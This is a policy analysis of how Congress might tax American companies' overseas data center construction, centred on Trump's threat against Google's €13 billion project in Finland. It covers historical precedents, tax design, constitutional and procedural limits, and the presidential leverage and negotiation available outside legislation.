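Congress has taxed investment abroad before. In July 1963 President Kennedy proposed the Interest Equalization Tax, a charge on Americans who bought foreign stocks and bonds. Foreigners were raising money in New York because interest rates were lower there than in Europe, and the dollars they took home added to the balance-of-payments deficit. That deficit reached an annual rate of $4.6 billion in the second quarter of 1963, according to the Senate Finance Committee's report *Interest Equalization Tax Act* (1964). According to the Coalition for Prosperous America's *US Capital Flow Management in the 1960s*, Kennedy's two alternatives were higher US interest rates, which would have raised unemployment, and direct controls on capital, which he thought too rigid.

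The *Interest Equalization Tax Act* (1964) charged Americans who bought foreign stock 15% of its value. The rate on bonds and other debt rose with maturity, from 2.75% at three years to 15% at 28½ years or more. Someone who bought $1 million of ten-year French bonds owed $77,000. To attract that buyer, the French borrower had to offer about one percentage point more in interest, because an extra $10,000 a year for ten years was then worth roughly $77,000 up front. That made borrowing in New York about as expensive as borrowing in Europe.

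Congress exempted direct investment, so an American company that owned at least 10% of a foreign business could put more money into it without paying the tax. A company building its own factory in Finland owed nothing. Without that exemption, the law would have suited Trump's purpose fairly well, because it treated money that a parent paid into a foreign company as a purchase of stock. At 15%, Google would owe €1.95 billion if it funded the whole Finnish project that way, but nothing if its Finnish subsidiary borrowed the money from European banks. To prevent this, a tax on data centers would have to apply to construction spending, wherever the money came from.

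Investors and borrowers found ways around the tax:

- The law exempted ordinary bank loans at first, so foreigners could borrow from American banks instead of selling bonds. Congress had let the president close this gap, and Johnson extended the tax to bank loans of a year or more in February 1965, as the Senate Finance Committee's *Interest Equalization Tax Extension Act of 1965* (1965) recounts.
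- Foreign companies sold dollar bonds in London and elsewhere in Europe to buyers who did not owe the tax. That market kept growing after the tax ended.
- Foreign stock that another American already owned was exempt. The Toronto Stock Exchange ran a separate market, apparently for these shares, with specially colored orders and a "z" on the ticker tape, according to a decision by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit (1970). Some sellers falsely certified that their shares qualified, and Congress tightened the rules in 1967.

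In 1967 Congress also let the president set the rate on stock from zero to 22.5%, with matching changes for bonds. Johnson chose 18.75%. Nixon cut the rate to 11.25% in 1969 and to zero in January 1974, and the tax expired that June. Falkowski (2023) concludes in *Johnson Signs the Interest Equalization Tax Act* that the tax did not solve the country's balance-of-payments problems.

### A tax on outsourced services

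Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, has proposed taxing companies that send service work abroad. His bill, the *Halting International Relocation of Employment Act* (2025), or HIRE Act, would charge an American company 25% of what it pays a foreign person for labor or services that benefit consumers in the United States. The company could not deduct the payment or the tax from its income. If it paid late, the penalty would be 50% of the unpaid tax each month, instead of the usual 0.5%.

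A data center provides a service, so the bill could reach Google's payments to Tuike, its Finnish subsidiary. But the bill covers only the share of the service that benefits American consumers. If Google's US parent paid all of Tuike's 2024 revenue of €452.7 million, and a tenth of the work served Americans, the tax would be €11.3 million and the lost deduction would cost about €9.5 million more. If the Finnish servers handled only European users, Google would owe nothing.

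To carry out Trump's threat, Congress would have to drop the bill's condition about American consumers. A 25% tax on everything Google paid Tuike would then come to about €113 million a year. This would also change the bill's purpose. Moreno wants to tax companies that replace American workers with foreign ones to serve American customers, but most of the work in a Finnish data center serves people in Europe.

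The HIRE Act is a useful model for taxing payments to foreign companies, and it directs the Treasury to write rules against avoiding the tax through related companies. Critics have called it a tariff on services. Bloomberg Government's *HIRE Act Would Make It Pricy to Be Competitive* (2025) argues that companies would pay more for information technology because trained American workers would not be immediately available. Congress has not passed the bill, which will expire when this Congress ends on January 3.

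### Wyden's tax on data centers at home

In August 2026, Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, published a plan to tax data centers in the United States. *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*, by the committee's Democratic staff, blames the construction boom for higher energy prices and strained water supplies, and warns that AI could displace many workers. It calls for the companies responsible to pay to help the people affected.

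The plan would end several tax breaks for new data centers, including the immediate write-off for equipment. It would also charge data center operators an excise tax at a "low single-digit rate" on gross receipts, meaning everything they earn from a data center before subtracting costs. At 3%, for example, an operator with $1 billion in receipts would owe $30 million even if it made no profit.

Wyden's tax would give companies a reason to build data centers abroad, the opposite of what Trump wants. Wyden's staff saw the problem but did not resolve it, writing that foreign data centers serving the US market merited "further consideration" and that barriers other than tax might keep companies from leaving. Under their plan for data centers in space, operators would owe the tax on services to US customers, and if an operator claimed to be foreign, the government would collect the tax from those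 customers. Congress could treat a data center in Finland the same way, although most customers of Google's data center there are probably not American.

Wyden released draft legislation on October 23. The Senate Finance Committee's announcement, *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), does not mention data centers abroad.

Other bills also focus on data centers in the United States. Rep. Salinas's *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act* (2026) would tax the electricity that data centers use. Senator Mark Warner's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* would deny AI data centers the immediate write-off. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on things ranging from computer equipment to robotaxis, but none of its 34 headings is a tax on building abroad.

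### Who would pay, and on what

Gordon and Patel complain in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that lawmakers are choosing among AI taxes before deciding what the tax is for. Trump's idea has the same problem, because the right rate depends on the tax's purpose. If the goal is to raise money, the rate must be low enough that companies will still build abroad and pay it, but if the goal is to stop construction, it should be high enough to deter them from building.

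A 5% tax on the Finnish project would come to €650 million, and Google might well build anyway. A 50% tax would come to €6.5 billion, and Google would very probably cancel, so the Treasury would collect nothing. The effective rate also depends on whether Google could deduct the tax. If its US parent deducted a €1.3 billion charge at the ordinary 21% rate, the real cost would be about €1.03 billion. A trade group estimated that full tariffs on chips and servers would add 15.6% to the cost of an American data center, so a 10% tax on foreign ones would not offset the added cost of building at home.

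Congress could choose among several tax bases:

| Tax base | Example for the Finnish project | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Construction cost | 10% of €13 billion: €1.3 billion as Google spends the money | A company can rent instead of building |
| Electrical capacity | €1 million a year per megawatt: €300 million a year if the sites use 300 megawatts | The same charge applies to AI training and photo storage |
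| Chip performance | A fixed charge per unit of computing power | The tax rises each time chips improve, unless Congress changes the rate |
| Payments to foreign operators | 10% of the rent on a site someone else owns | A company that owns its data center may pay no rent |

Construction cost is the easiest tax base to measure because companies already record what they spend on buildings and equipment. The tax should also cover replacement servers. Otherwise, a company could open a nearly empty building, pay a small tax, and fill it later.

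The law would also have to specify who owes the tax. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would have trouble collecting from a Finnish company like Tuike, so Congress would probably tax the American parent on what its foreign subsidiaries build.

### Renting and foreign partners

If the tax applied only to construction, Google could avoid it by renting data centers instead of building them. A Finnish developer could build the same €13 billion project and rent it to Google for 15 years. To recover its costs and earn 7% a year, the developer would charge about €1.43 billion a year.

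Congress could tax the rent at the same rate. Google would then pay €143 million a year, and 15 years of those payments are worth the same today as a €1.3 billion tax on construction. Taxing both construction and rent would remove most of the advantage of renting. But Congress would have to prevent double taxation. If the American developer Digital Realty built the site and Google rented it, both would owe tax on the same building.

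Companies could also avoid the tax by taking on a foreign partner. If the tax applied only to companies that Americans control, Google could own 49% of the Finnish project and a Finnish pension fund 51%. Congress could respond by taxing any American owner with a stake of at least 10% on its share of the project. Google would then owe 10% of its €6.37 billion share, or €637 million. That is still less than half of the full tax, even though Google might use every server.

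Wyden's staff wrote stricter rules for similar arrangements in the United States. The rules would apply to any data center owned, leased or run by a very large operator, such as a company with more than $25 billion of data center assets. They would also apply if a customer that spends at least $2 billion a year on data center services uses more than half of the site, or if a company arranged financing or guarantees that amounted to control. The rules would set a minimum for taxable receipts based on the site's costs, so a company could not reduce its tax by undercharging itself.

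Under rules like these, Congress could tax Google on the whole Finnish site even if Google owned none of the building. But enforcement would depend on records held by a Finnish developer with no duty to answer the IRS. Congress could write the law to presume that Google used the whole site unless Google showed otherwise. A European cloud company with no American owners or customers would still owe none of this tax, so it could offer European customers a lower price than Google.

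### What the Constitution allows

Google could not avoid the tax on the ground that its data center is in Finland. In *Cook v. Tait* (1924), the Supreme Court upheld a US income tax on George Cook, an American living in Mexico City whose income came from property in Mexico. The Court reasoned that the government benefits its citizens and their property wherever they are, so its power to tax them does not depend on location. Google's parent, Alphabet, is a Delaware company and is in much the same position as Cook. The case concerned an income tax, but nothing in the Court's reasoning suggests that excise taxes are different.

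A tax on Alphabet for what its subsidiary does would be slightly harder to defend in court. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Court upheld a tax on a couple for their share of an Indian company's profits, which the company had never paid out to them. The majority stressed that it was deciding only whether Congress could attribute a company's income to its shareholders. Alphabet might argue that the ruling doesn't let Congress attribute a subsidiary's construction to its parent. Congress could avoid that argument by taxing something Alphabet does itself, such as funding the project or agreeing to use it.

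#### An excise or a property tax

Congress must divide a "direct tax", which includes a tax on property, among the states by population. This rule would make Trump's tax unworkable. If the tax had to raise $10 billion, people and companies in Alabama, which has about 1.5% of the population, would have to pay $150 million even if none of them owned a data center abroad.

An excise only has to follow the same rules throughout the United States. The Court has treated taxes on particular uses of property as excises, including the gift tax, which it upheld in 1929. A tax on building a data center or putting it into service would very likely qualify. A yearly tax on owning one would be riskier. Congress could reduce the risk by taxing the business of operating the data center instead, since in 1911 the Court upheld, as an excise, a tax on doing business as a corporation.

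The ban on export taxes creates a problem for taxing servers shipped from the United States. If Google sent €6 billion of servers from Texas to Finland, a 10% tax on the data center's construction cost would include €600 million for those servers. Google could object that the same servers would be untaxed if they stayed in Texas. The government would answer that it was taxing construction after the export had ended, and it would probably win. Exempting exported servers would avoid the dispute, but it would cut the tax to €700 million and encourage Google to ship servers through Texas.

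#### A tax or a penalty

The 1922 child labor case and the 2012 health insurance case offer several tests besides the size of the charge. A company owed the full child labor charge even if it employed only one child for one day, but only if it knew the child's age. Labor inspectors helped enforce the charge. In the health insurance case, *NFIB v. Sebelius*, the IRS collected the payment through the tax system, and people owed it whether or not they meant to go without insurance.

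A 10% charge that rises with spending and is paid to the IRS would look like a tax in every respect. A 200% charge might not, but Congress could probably still defend it under its power over foreign commerce, which would also let it ban building data centers abroad. The law would be easier to defend if it named both that power and the power to tax.

#### Projects already under way

Congress can change taxes retroactively within limits. In *United States v. Carlton* (1994), the Supreme Court upheld a law that took away an estate tax deduction about a year after Congress had created it, because the law had a legitimate purpose and reached back only a modest time. The Court distinguished its 1920s decisions striking down retroactive gift taxes partly on the ground that those taxes were wholly new. Google would argue that a data center tax is also new.

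The Interest Equalization Tax is a good precedent for taxing transactions made before a law is signed. Congress applied it to purchases made after July 18, 1963, the day Kennedy proposed it, although Johnson did not sign the law until September 1964. A data center tax could similarly start on November 20, 2026. The comparison is imperfect because Kennedy had announced rates and exemptions, so investors could work out what they would owe, while Trump gave companies no details to use in such a calculation. A safer starting date would be the day a committee published a bill.

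A charge on money Google spent in Hamina years ago would be much harder to defend. A yearly tax on operating the same site would not be retroactive, since it would apply only to future use.

#### Letting the president set the rate

Trump might want a law that lets him choose the rate. Congress can delegate that decision if it gives the president an "intelligible principle" to follow. In 1928 the Supreme Court upheld such a delegation for a tariff that the president could adjust to match differences in production costs. In 1989 it refused to apply a stricter rule to taxes than to other laws. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, a 2025 case about telephone subsidies, six justices rejected an argument that Congress must set a rate or a dollar limit when it lets an agency raise money.

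Congress could therefore set a range of rates, such as zero to 25%, and tell the president to choose one that keeps a certain share of American companies' most advanced computing in the country. The 1967 law on foreign securities is a close model. But a Democratic Congress might not give Trump that choice after a year of litigation over his tariffs.

### The votes it would need

A tax bill has to start in the House, but the Senate can replace almost all of its text. For example, the Affordable Care Act began as a House bill about tax credits for military homebuyers. Most bills need 60 senators to end debate, but certain tax and spending bills can avoid that requirement through budget reconciliation.

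| Route | House | Senate | President |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bill | Majority | 60 votes to end debate, then a majority | Must sign |
| Reconciliation | Majority | Majority, with the vice president breaking a tie | Must sign |
| Overriding a veto | 290 if everyone votes | 67 if everyone votes | No signature |

Before using reconciliation, both chambers must pass a budget resolution that instructs their tax committees to write a bill. Senators can object to any provision that does not change spending or revenue, or that changes them only as a side effect of some other policy. A 10% tax would probably pass this test, but a ban would fail it.

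A very high tax could also fail, because Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation, which estimates how much each tax will raise, might conclude that nobody would pay a 100% tax on building abroad. Moving construction home could cost the Treasury money in the early years, because a company can immediately write off €6 billion of chips installed in Ohio. Supporters would need a rate low enough that some companies kept building abroad and paid the tax, which falls short of what Trump promised.

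Reconciliation also exposes a bill to amendments. Germane amendments need 50 votes instead of 60, so the bill's supporters must hold 50 votes together to defeat each one (EY, 2026). If Republicans brought up a tax on data centers abroad, Democrats could propose extending it to domestic ones and force senators to vote on it.

### The last weeks of this Congress

Republicans control both chambers until January 3, 2027, but they have struggled to pass much since losing the election. Some wanted one more reconciliation bill. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana called for a narrow one with more defense spending (Meyer and Dillard, 2026, *After losing Congress, will Republicans finally manage to pass their agenda?*). On November 11, Political Wire's *Republicans Struggle to Find One Last Win in Congress* (2026) relayed a report that Senate Majority Leader John Thune was not sure he had the votes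 for any party-line bill.

By November 19, the day before Trump's remarks, the effort had nearly collapsed. Rosenberg (2026), in *Republican Hopes Fade for Passing Major Lame-Duck Priorities*, reports that Republican senators had met for hours without producing a clear plan for the $350 billion in defense money that Trump wanted. House Republicans probably lacked the votes to pass such a bill anyway. Nine of them had missed every vote that week, compared with three Democrats, so Republicans had no working majority. Their leaders canceled a procedural vote after 14 Republican members did not show up.

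When Congress returned on November 30, it had less than three weeks of scheduled work left and a December 11 deadline to avoid a government shutdown, according to Political Wire's *Congress Strains to Finish Lame-Duck Business* (2026). It also had the defense bill, the farm bill and changes to energy permitting to consider. Leaders could in theory attach a data center tax to one of these, as they attached the outbound investment law to last year's defense bill. But Congress had debated that law for years, while nobody has published a rate, a definition or a revenue estimate for this tax. An ordinary bill would still need Democratic votes in the Senate.

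### Where the parties stand

Neither the Republican leaders in Congress, Thune and House Speaker Mike Johnson, nor the Democratic leaders, Chuck Schumer and Hakeem Jeffries, appear to have taken a public position on taxing data centers abroad. Their positions on related bills are only limited evidence of their views.

Schumer co-sponsored the worker assistance bill that Wyden released on October 23, but the Senate Finance Committee announcement does not name him as a sponsor of the data center tax. Senator Elizabeth Warren also supports the worker bill, and Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) calls her a leading proponent of taxing the AI industry. Democrats had about half a dozen competing AI plans by August, according to NOTUS's *Democrats’ Split on AI Grows as a New Plan Emerges*. Ramzanali cites a poll in which 64% of voters in presidential battleground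 states supported new taxes on AI and large technology companies.

Republicans are divided in a different way. Moreno's bill suggests that some would tax American companies for sending work abroad, but Trump and the Republican Senate have mainly tried to make building at home easier. The day before Trump's remarks, the Senate passed a bipartisan bill that would speed up approval of power plants and transmission lines and make data centers pay for the energy they use. Trump told reporters it would lead to "tremendous amounts of new building", the Associated Press reported.

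From January, Democrats will decide which tax bills reach a vote, and Wyden is in line to chair the Finance Committee. They could pass his tax on American data centers through reconciliation without Republican votes, but Trump could veto it. Trump cannot get his tax on overseas data centers without Democrats. The two sides could bargain, because a tax on American data centers works better if companies cannot escape it by building abroad. Congress could, for example, charge 3% of receipts at home and 6% overseas. Trump would have to sign a tax on the American data centers he has been urging communities to welcome, and Democrats would have to accept that some projects planned for Finland might come to their own states.

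## Pressure without a legal order: Google's plans in Finland

Trump does not need a law to ask Google to drop its project in Finland, and he has already asked. In September 2026 he wrote that he was "not happy" with the plan and wanted the company to reconsider. Google does not appear to have changed the amount, the sites or the schedule since then. Work has stopped at two of the four sites because a Finnish environmental regulator halted it.

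A president can back up such a request by granting or withholding contracts, permits, merger approvals and tariff exemptions. The law limits how he may use these powers, but those limits help only companies willing to sue, and most companies prefer to negotiate. When Trump pressed Apple to stop building in India, for example, the company promised to spend more in the United States but kept expanding in India.

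### From the announcement to the threat

On September 9, Google announced that it would invest at least €13 billion in Finland in 2027 and 2028. The money would go to Hamina, where Google already runs a data center, and to Kajaani, Muhos and Vaala. Google called this its largest single investment in Europe (Fortune, 2026). Google estimated that construction would support more than 37,000 jobs and add €3.6 billion a year to Finland's economy.

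Google had also signed long-term contracts to buy power in Finland. Evertiq's *Google to invest €13 billion in Finnish AI infrastructure* (2026) describes a 22-year agreement with the Finnish utility Fortum, tied to the Loviisa nuclear plant. Google's *Our blueprint for responsible clean energy growth in Finland* puts the company's contracts for new Finnish wind power at 629 megawatts in total.

Trump objected on his social network, Truth Social, five days after the announcement. He wrote that Google wanted to build in Finland only because it found permits too hard to get in the United States, according to Kaleva's *Trump* (2026). That is doubtful, since Google gets large approvals at home too. In November, Baxtel, a data center directory, reported that a county in New Mexico had approved $130 billion in bonds for a Google data center. The approval does not commit Google to spend that much,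 but the amount is more than eight times the size of the Finnish plan.

Prime Minister Petteri Orpo said the next day that he was not very worried. He saw no possibility of Google withdrawing, given its "big contracts and commitments", and he read Trump's post as a message to a domestic audience about making investment easier (Suopanki, 2026, *Pääministeri Orpo ei usko Googlen vetäytyvän Suomen-investoinneista Trumpin vuoksi*). President Alexander Stubb said the investment would be good for relations between Finland and the US (Kaleva, 2026, *Googlen Suomen-investoinnit ovat hyväksi Suomen ja USA:n suhteelle, sanoo Stubb AFP:lle*). Later that month he told Fox News Digital that Finland offered cybersecurity, clean energy and a growing AI industry (Curto, 2026, *Google bets $15B on Finland as nation's president explains why*).

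Trump then used Finland as his only example on November 20. Neither Google nor the European Commission appears to have answered him publicly by early December. In August 2025 the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centers, so it expects to keep importing American technology. An EU law, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, allows retaliation when another country uses trade or investment to force a change in European policy. It probably would not apply here, because Trump is trying to change Google's decision and has not asked Finland to change any policy.

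### What has changed at the sites

Google's problems in Finland began before Trump's first post. In April its Finnish subsidiary, Tuike Finland, asked the country's Licensing and Supervision Authority (LVV) for a ruling that would let it get permits for its Muhos site without waiting for an environmental impact assessment. LVV replied in May that the area to be logged was large enough to need the normal assessment. Demokraatti's *Muhoksen Google-työmaahakkuilta puuttui vaikutusarviointi* (2026) reports that Tuike logged the site without one and that it had a €26 million land use agreement with the municipality.

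*Google Finland cleared about 250,000 trees for a planned data centre* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the cleared area at Muhos at 330 hectares. On October 6 the authority told Tuike to halt work that alters the land at Muhos and Kajaani until the assessments are finished (Koskela, 2026, in *LVV*). Google said it had acted in good faith, and its country manager later apologized.

| Site | Status |
|---|---|
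| Hamina | Existing data center, with an expansion planned |
| Kajaani | Site work stopped in October |
| Muhos | Site work stopped in October |
| Vaala | In development, with only preliminary infrastructure work |

*Google ilmoittaa jatkavansa töitä Muhoksella ja Kajaanissa vasta ympäristövaikutusten arvioinnin valmistuttua* (Rahko, 2026) reported on October 14 that Google intends to resume work at the two halted sites only after the assessments. Google was still working through the process in November, when the authority gave it more time to submit a water management report for Muhos, according to *Google sai lisäaikaa Muhoksen vesienhallintaselvityksen toimittamiseen* (Rahko, 2026). Google would have had less reason to ask for more time if it were preparing to leave, although the extension came two weeks before Trump's second threat.

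Finnish politics could also change the project. The Express Tribune's *Finnish town braces for change from Google data centres* (2026) reports that a citizens' initiative for stricter data center rules gathered more than 50,000 signatures in three days, enough to require a review. Stanciuc reports that more than 96,000 people had backed a petition for a data center fee by late October.

### What Trump could offer or withhold

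Google sells cloud and AI services to the federal government. In 2025 the Defense Department gave it an AI contract worth up to $200 million, and it is one of four companies that share a military cloud program worth up to $9 billion. But Alphabet's revenue passed $400 billion that year, so losing federal contracts alone would probably not make it cancel a project it valued.

Federal permits might matter more. State and local governments approve most of what a data center needs, but federal agencies control building in many wetlands, the use of federal land and the operation of nuclear plants. Google has agreed to buy power from the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, which needs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's approval to restart. Trump's officials have already mixed permits with other demands. In April 2025 the Interior Department halted construction of Empire Wind, a wind farm off New York,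 and let it resume a month later. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum welcomed what he described as New York's willingness to allow new gas pipelines, but the state's governor denied making a deal.

Merger reviews give the government its strongest position, because companies cannot complete a deal until the review ends. In June 2025 Trump let Japan's Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel after the companies gave the government a "golden share". U.S. Steel now needs the president's consent to move production or jobs out of the country. That September, the company dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois after the Commerce Secretary warned that Trump would use his veto.

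The government could demand a veto from Nippon because the law lets a president block foreign takeovers on security grounds. A similar veto over Google's foreign projects would give Trump what he wants in Finland, but that law doesn't let him demand one, because Google is building there, not being taken over by a foreign company. Trump can also no longer hold up Google's largest acquisition, the $32 billion purchase of the security company Wiz, which closed in March 2026.

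Trump could instead extend the chip tariff and threaten to deny Google the exemption for its American data centers. This would be his most credible threat, because he could act without an agency first finding fault with Google.

Trump could also ask for a voluntary pledge. In January 2026 he announced that Microsoft would change how it pays for electricity. The next day the company promised to cover the cost of powering its data centers and not to ask local governments for lower property taxes. In March, Google and several other companies signed a White House pledge to pay for their own power. No law required them to sign, and a pledge about where they build their most advanced AI data centers could work the same way.

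### What Apple and Intel gave

Apple's dispute with Trump is the one most like Google's. In February 2025, Apple said it would spend $500 billion in the United States over four years. In May, Trump said he had told Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, that he did not want the company building in India, where it had been moving iPhone assembly from China. He then threatened a tariff of at least 25% on iPhones made abroad.

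Cook went to the White House in August and added $100 billion to the pledge. At the same event, Trump announced plans for a 100% tariff on chips and said companies building in the United States, such as Apple, would not have to pay it. Apple offered Trump money and a public success, and got protection from a tariff that did not exist yet. It would probably have spent some of the $600 billion anyway.

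Google could make a similar offer. It had already announced $40 billion for Texas in November 2025, and it could present its next American projects as a response to Trump without giving up its plans in Finland.

On August 7, 2025, Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over past investments in Chinese companies. Tan met Trump four days later, and on August 22 Intel announced that the US government would take a stake of about 10% in the company.

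| Intel gave | Intel received |
|---|---|
| 433.3 million new shares at $20.47 each, below the market price | $8.9 billion, which the government had already awarded it but not yet paid |
| A warrant for another 5%, usable if Intel gives up majority control of its chip factories | Release from profit-sharing and repayment terms on earlier grants |
| | A promise that the government would vote with Intel's board on most matters |
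| | An end to Trump's calls for Tan to resign |

The voting promise limits how far the government can use its shares to run Intel. The deal shows how quickly a personal attack can turn into a negotiation, but Intel was losing money and needed the grants. Google's Finnish project doesn't depend on federal money, so Trump has less to bargain with.

### What procurement law allows

The Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949 lets a president set policies for federal contractors to make government purchasing economical and efficient. Presidents have used this power for much broader aims. In 1979 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld President Carter's requirement that large contractors follow his limits on wages and prices, reasoning that lower inflation would also reduce what the government paid.

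Later courts have often demanded a closer connection. In 1996 the same court rejected President Clinton's order against contractors that permanently replaced strikers, because it conflicted with labor law. When President Biden required contractors' employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19, three appeals courts ruled against him. A fourth upheld the requirement but withdrew that decision after Biden ended the policy.

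If Trump ordered agencies to buy cloud services only from companies that build no data centers abroad, the order would exclude Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. The government would have fewer bidders and probably pay higher prices, which would be hard to call economical. He could argue that companies with all their servers in the United States are more secure suppliers, but agencies can already protect their own data directly. The Defense Department, for instance, generally requires cloud contractors to keep its data in the country.

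A narrower preference would have a better chance. An agency could give extra credit to a bidder that kept spare capacity in the United States for emergencies, because the agency would be buying that capacity. Google could earn the credit by keeping spare capacity in Ohio and still build in Finland.

Agencies also may not blacklist a company informally. They must generally let qualified companies compete, and formally excluding one requires notice and a chance to respond. If officials stopped considering Google's bids because of its plans in Finland, the company could sue over the unofficial exclusion, though it would need evidence that this was why it kept losing.

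### *NRA v. Vullo* and threats outside speech

After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers and banks in New York, urged them to cut ties with the National Rifle Association (NRA). The NRA alleged that she privately told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups.

In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that, if these allegations were true, Vullo had violated the First Amendment. An official may criticize a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but may not use government power to coerce them into punishing the group for its speech. To tell persuasion from coercion, courts look at the official's words and tone, whether she has power over the listener, whether the listener took her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned consequences.

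Trump's words about Finland would meet several of these tests. He has power over Google, and he promised "tremendous penalties". But *Vullo* protects speech, which does not include building a data center in Muhos. Google could rely on the ruling if Trump punished it for criticizing his policy, but not merely because he wanted its data center somewhere else.

The AI company Anthropic relied on this kind of protection in 2026. It had refused to drop limits on the military's use of its models, so Trump told agencies to stop using them, and the Defense Department labeled the company a supply chain risk. In March a federal judge in California blocked those measures, finding that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticizing its position. But in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation under another law while it considered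 the case. A company that argues with Trump in public may have a stronger constitutional claim than one that builds data centers overseas without commenting.

Apart from free-speech protections, Google's best protection is the rule that agencies must base their decisions on factors Congress made relevant. In 1971, the federal appeals court in Washington sent a bridge approval back to the Transportation Secretary, partly because a congressman had threatened to withhold subway money until the bridge went ahead. By the same reasoning, an agency could not lawfully refuse Google a wetlands permit in Ohio because of a data center in Finland. The rule is weaker where Congress gave the president wide discretion, as it did with national security tariffs.

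### Why companies seldom sue

Google has nothing to challenge in court yet. Courts normally review orders and final agency decisions, and Trump has only written a post and made some spoken remarks. Even if an agency later refused Google a permit, it could give an ordinary reason, and Google would have to prove that the real reason was its plans in Finland.

Google could also end up worse off by winning in court than by giving in. A lawsuit over one contract would not stop officials from delaying another, and a company of Google's size always has something waiting for approval. Google has settled with Trump before. In September 2025 its subsidiary YouTube agreed to pay $24.5 million to end his lawsuit over the 2021 suspension of his account, and $22 million of that was for a new White House ballroom.

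Law firms mostly negotiated with Trump even though they had the skills to sue. In 2025 he issued orders against several firms that threatened their access to federal buildings and their clients' contracts. Nine firms, some of which he had not yet targeted, promised a total of $940 million in free legal work. Four others sued and won in district court. The firms that settled were probably more worried about losing clients while they waited for a ruling than about losing the case.

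### A bargaining move or a deterrent

Much of the evidence fits Orpo's view that Trump is bargaining or speaking to voters. Trump said companies "can" build abroad almost immediately after saying they could not, and he does not appear to have published any legal text since. He had tied his September complaint to American permits, which he wants to make easier to get. He has also supported American data centers in Britain and the Gulf, so he does not object to every foreign project.

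He has treated the film industry similarly. In May 2025 he threatened a 100% tariff on films made abroad, although there was no obvious way to put a tariff on a film. He does not appear to have imposed it, and by November 2026 he was promoting tax incentives for filming at home. But he carried out many of his other tariff threats in 2025, so Google could not safely assume he was bluffing.

The opposing view is that a vague threat affects investment even if nothing follows. *Google's project is in the right country* (Wasara, 2025) argues that unpredictable taxes worry large companies more than high ones. This is an opinion about Finland's own taxes, but economists have found something similar in trade. Before China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, Congress could have sharply raised tariffs on Chinese goods at each annual review, but it never did. Kyle Handley and Nuno Limão estimated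 in 2017 that removing this threat explained more than a third of the growth in China's exports to the United States from 2000 to 2005.

Google can only guess what tax rate it might face, whereas Chinese exporters knew the possible tariff rates. If Google thought there was a 20% chance of a 10% construction tax, the expected cost would be €260 million, or 2% of the Finnish investment. That could lead it to choose Ohio over Finland for a project still being planned, if the choice were close, but would be unlikely to make it abandon sites where it has already arranged land and power. A possible ban is more worrying because the more Google spends, the more it could lose, which gives it a reason to build in stages or rent.

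No company appears to have canceled a foreign data center because of Trump's remarks, but only two weeks have passed, and companies rarely cite a president's threats when they change plans. Cedar News' *Professori arvioi* (2026), which summarizes a Finnish newspaper story from the day after the briefing, says only that the managers of Google's project have plenty to think about.

The evidence for bargaining is stronger so far, but Google's plans in Finland don't yet settle the question. Google has to wait for the environmental assessments at Muhos and Kajaani, so it can put off a decision there without appearing to give in to Trump. Once it has finished the assessments, further delay will be harder to explain.
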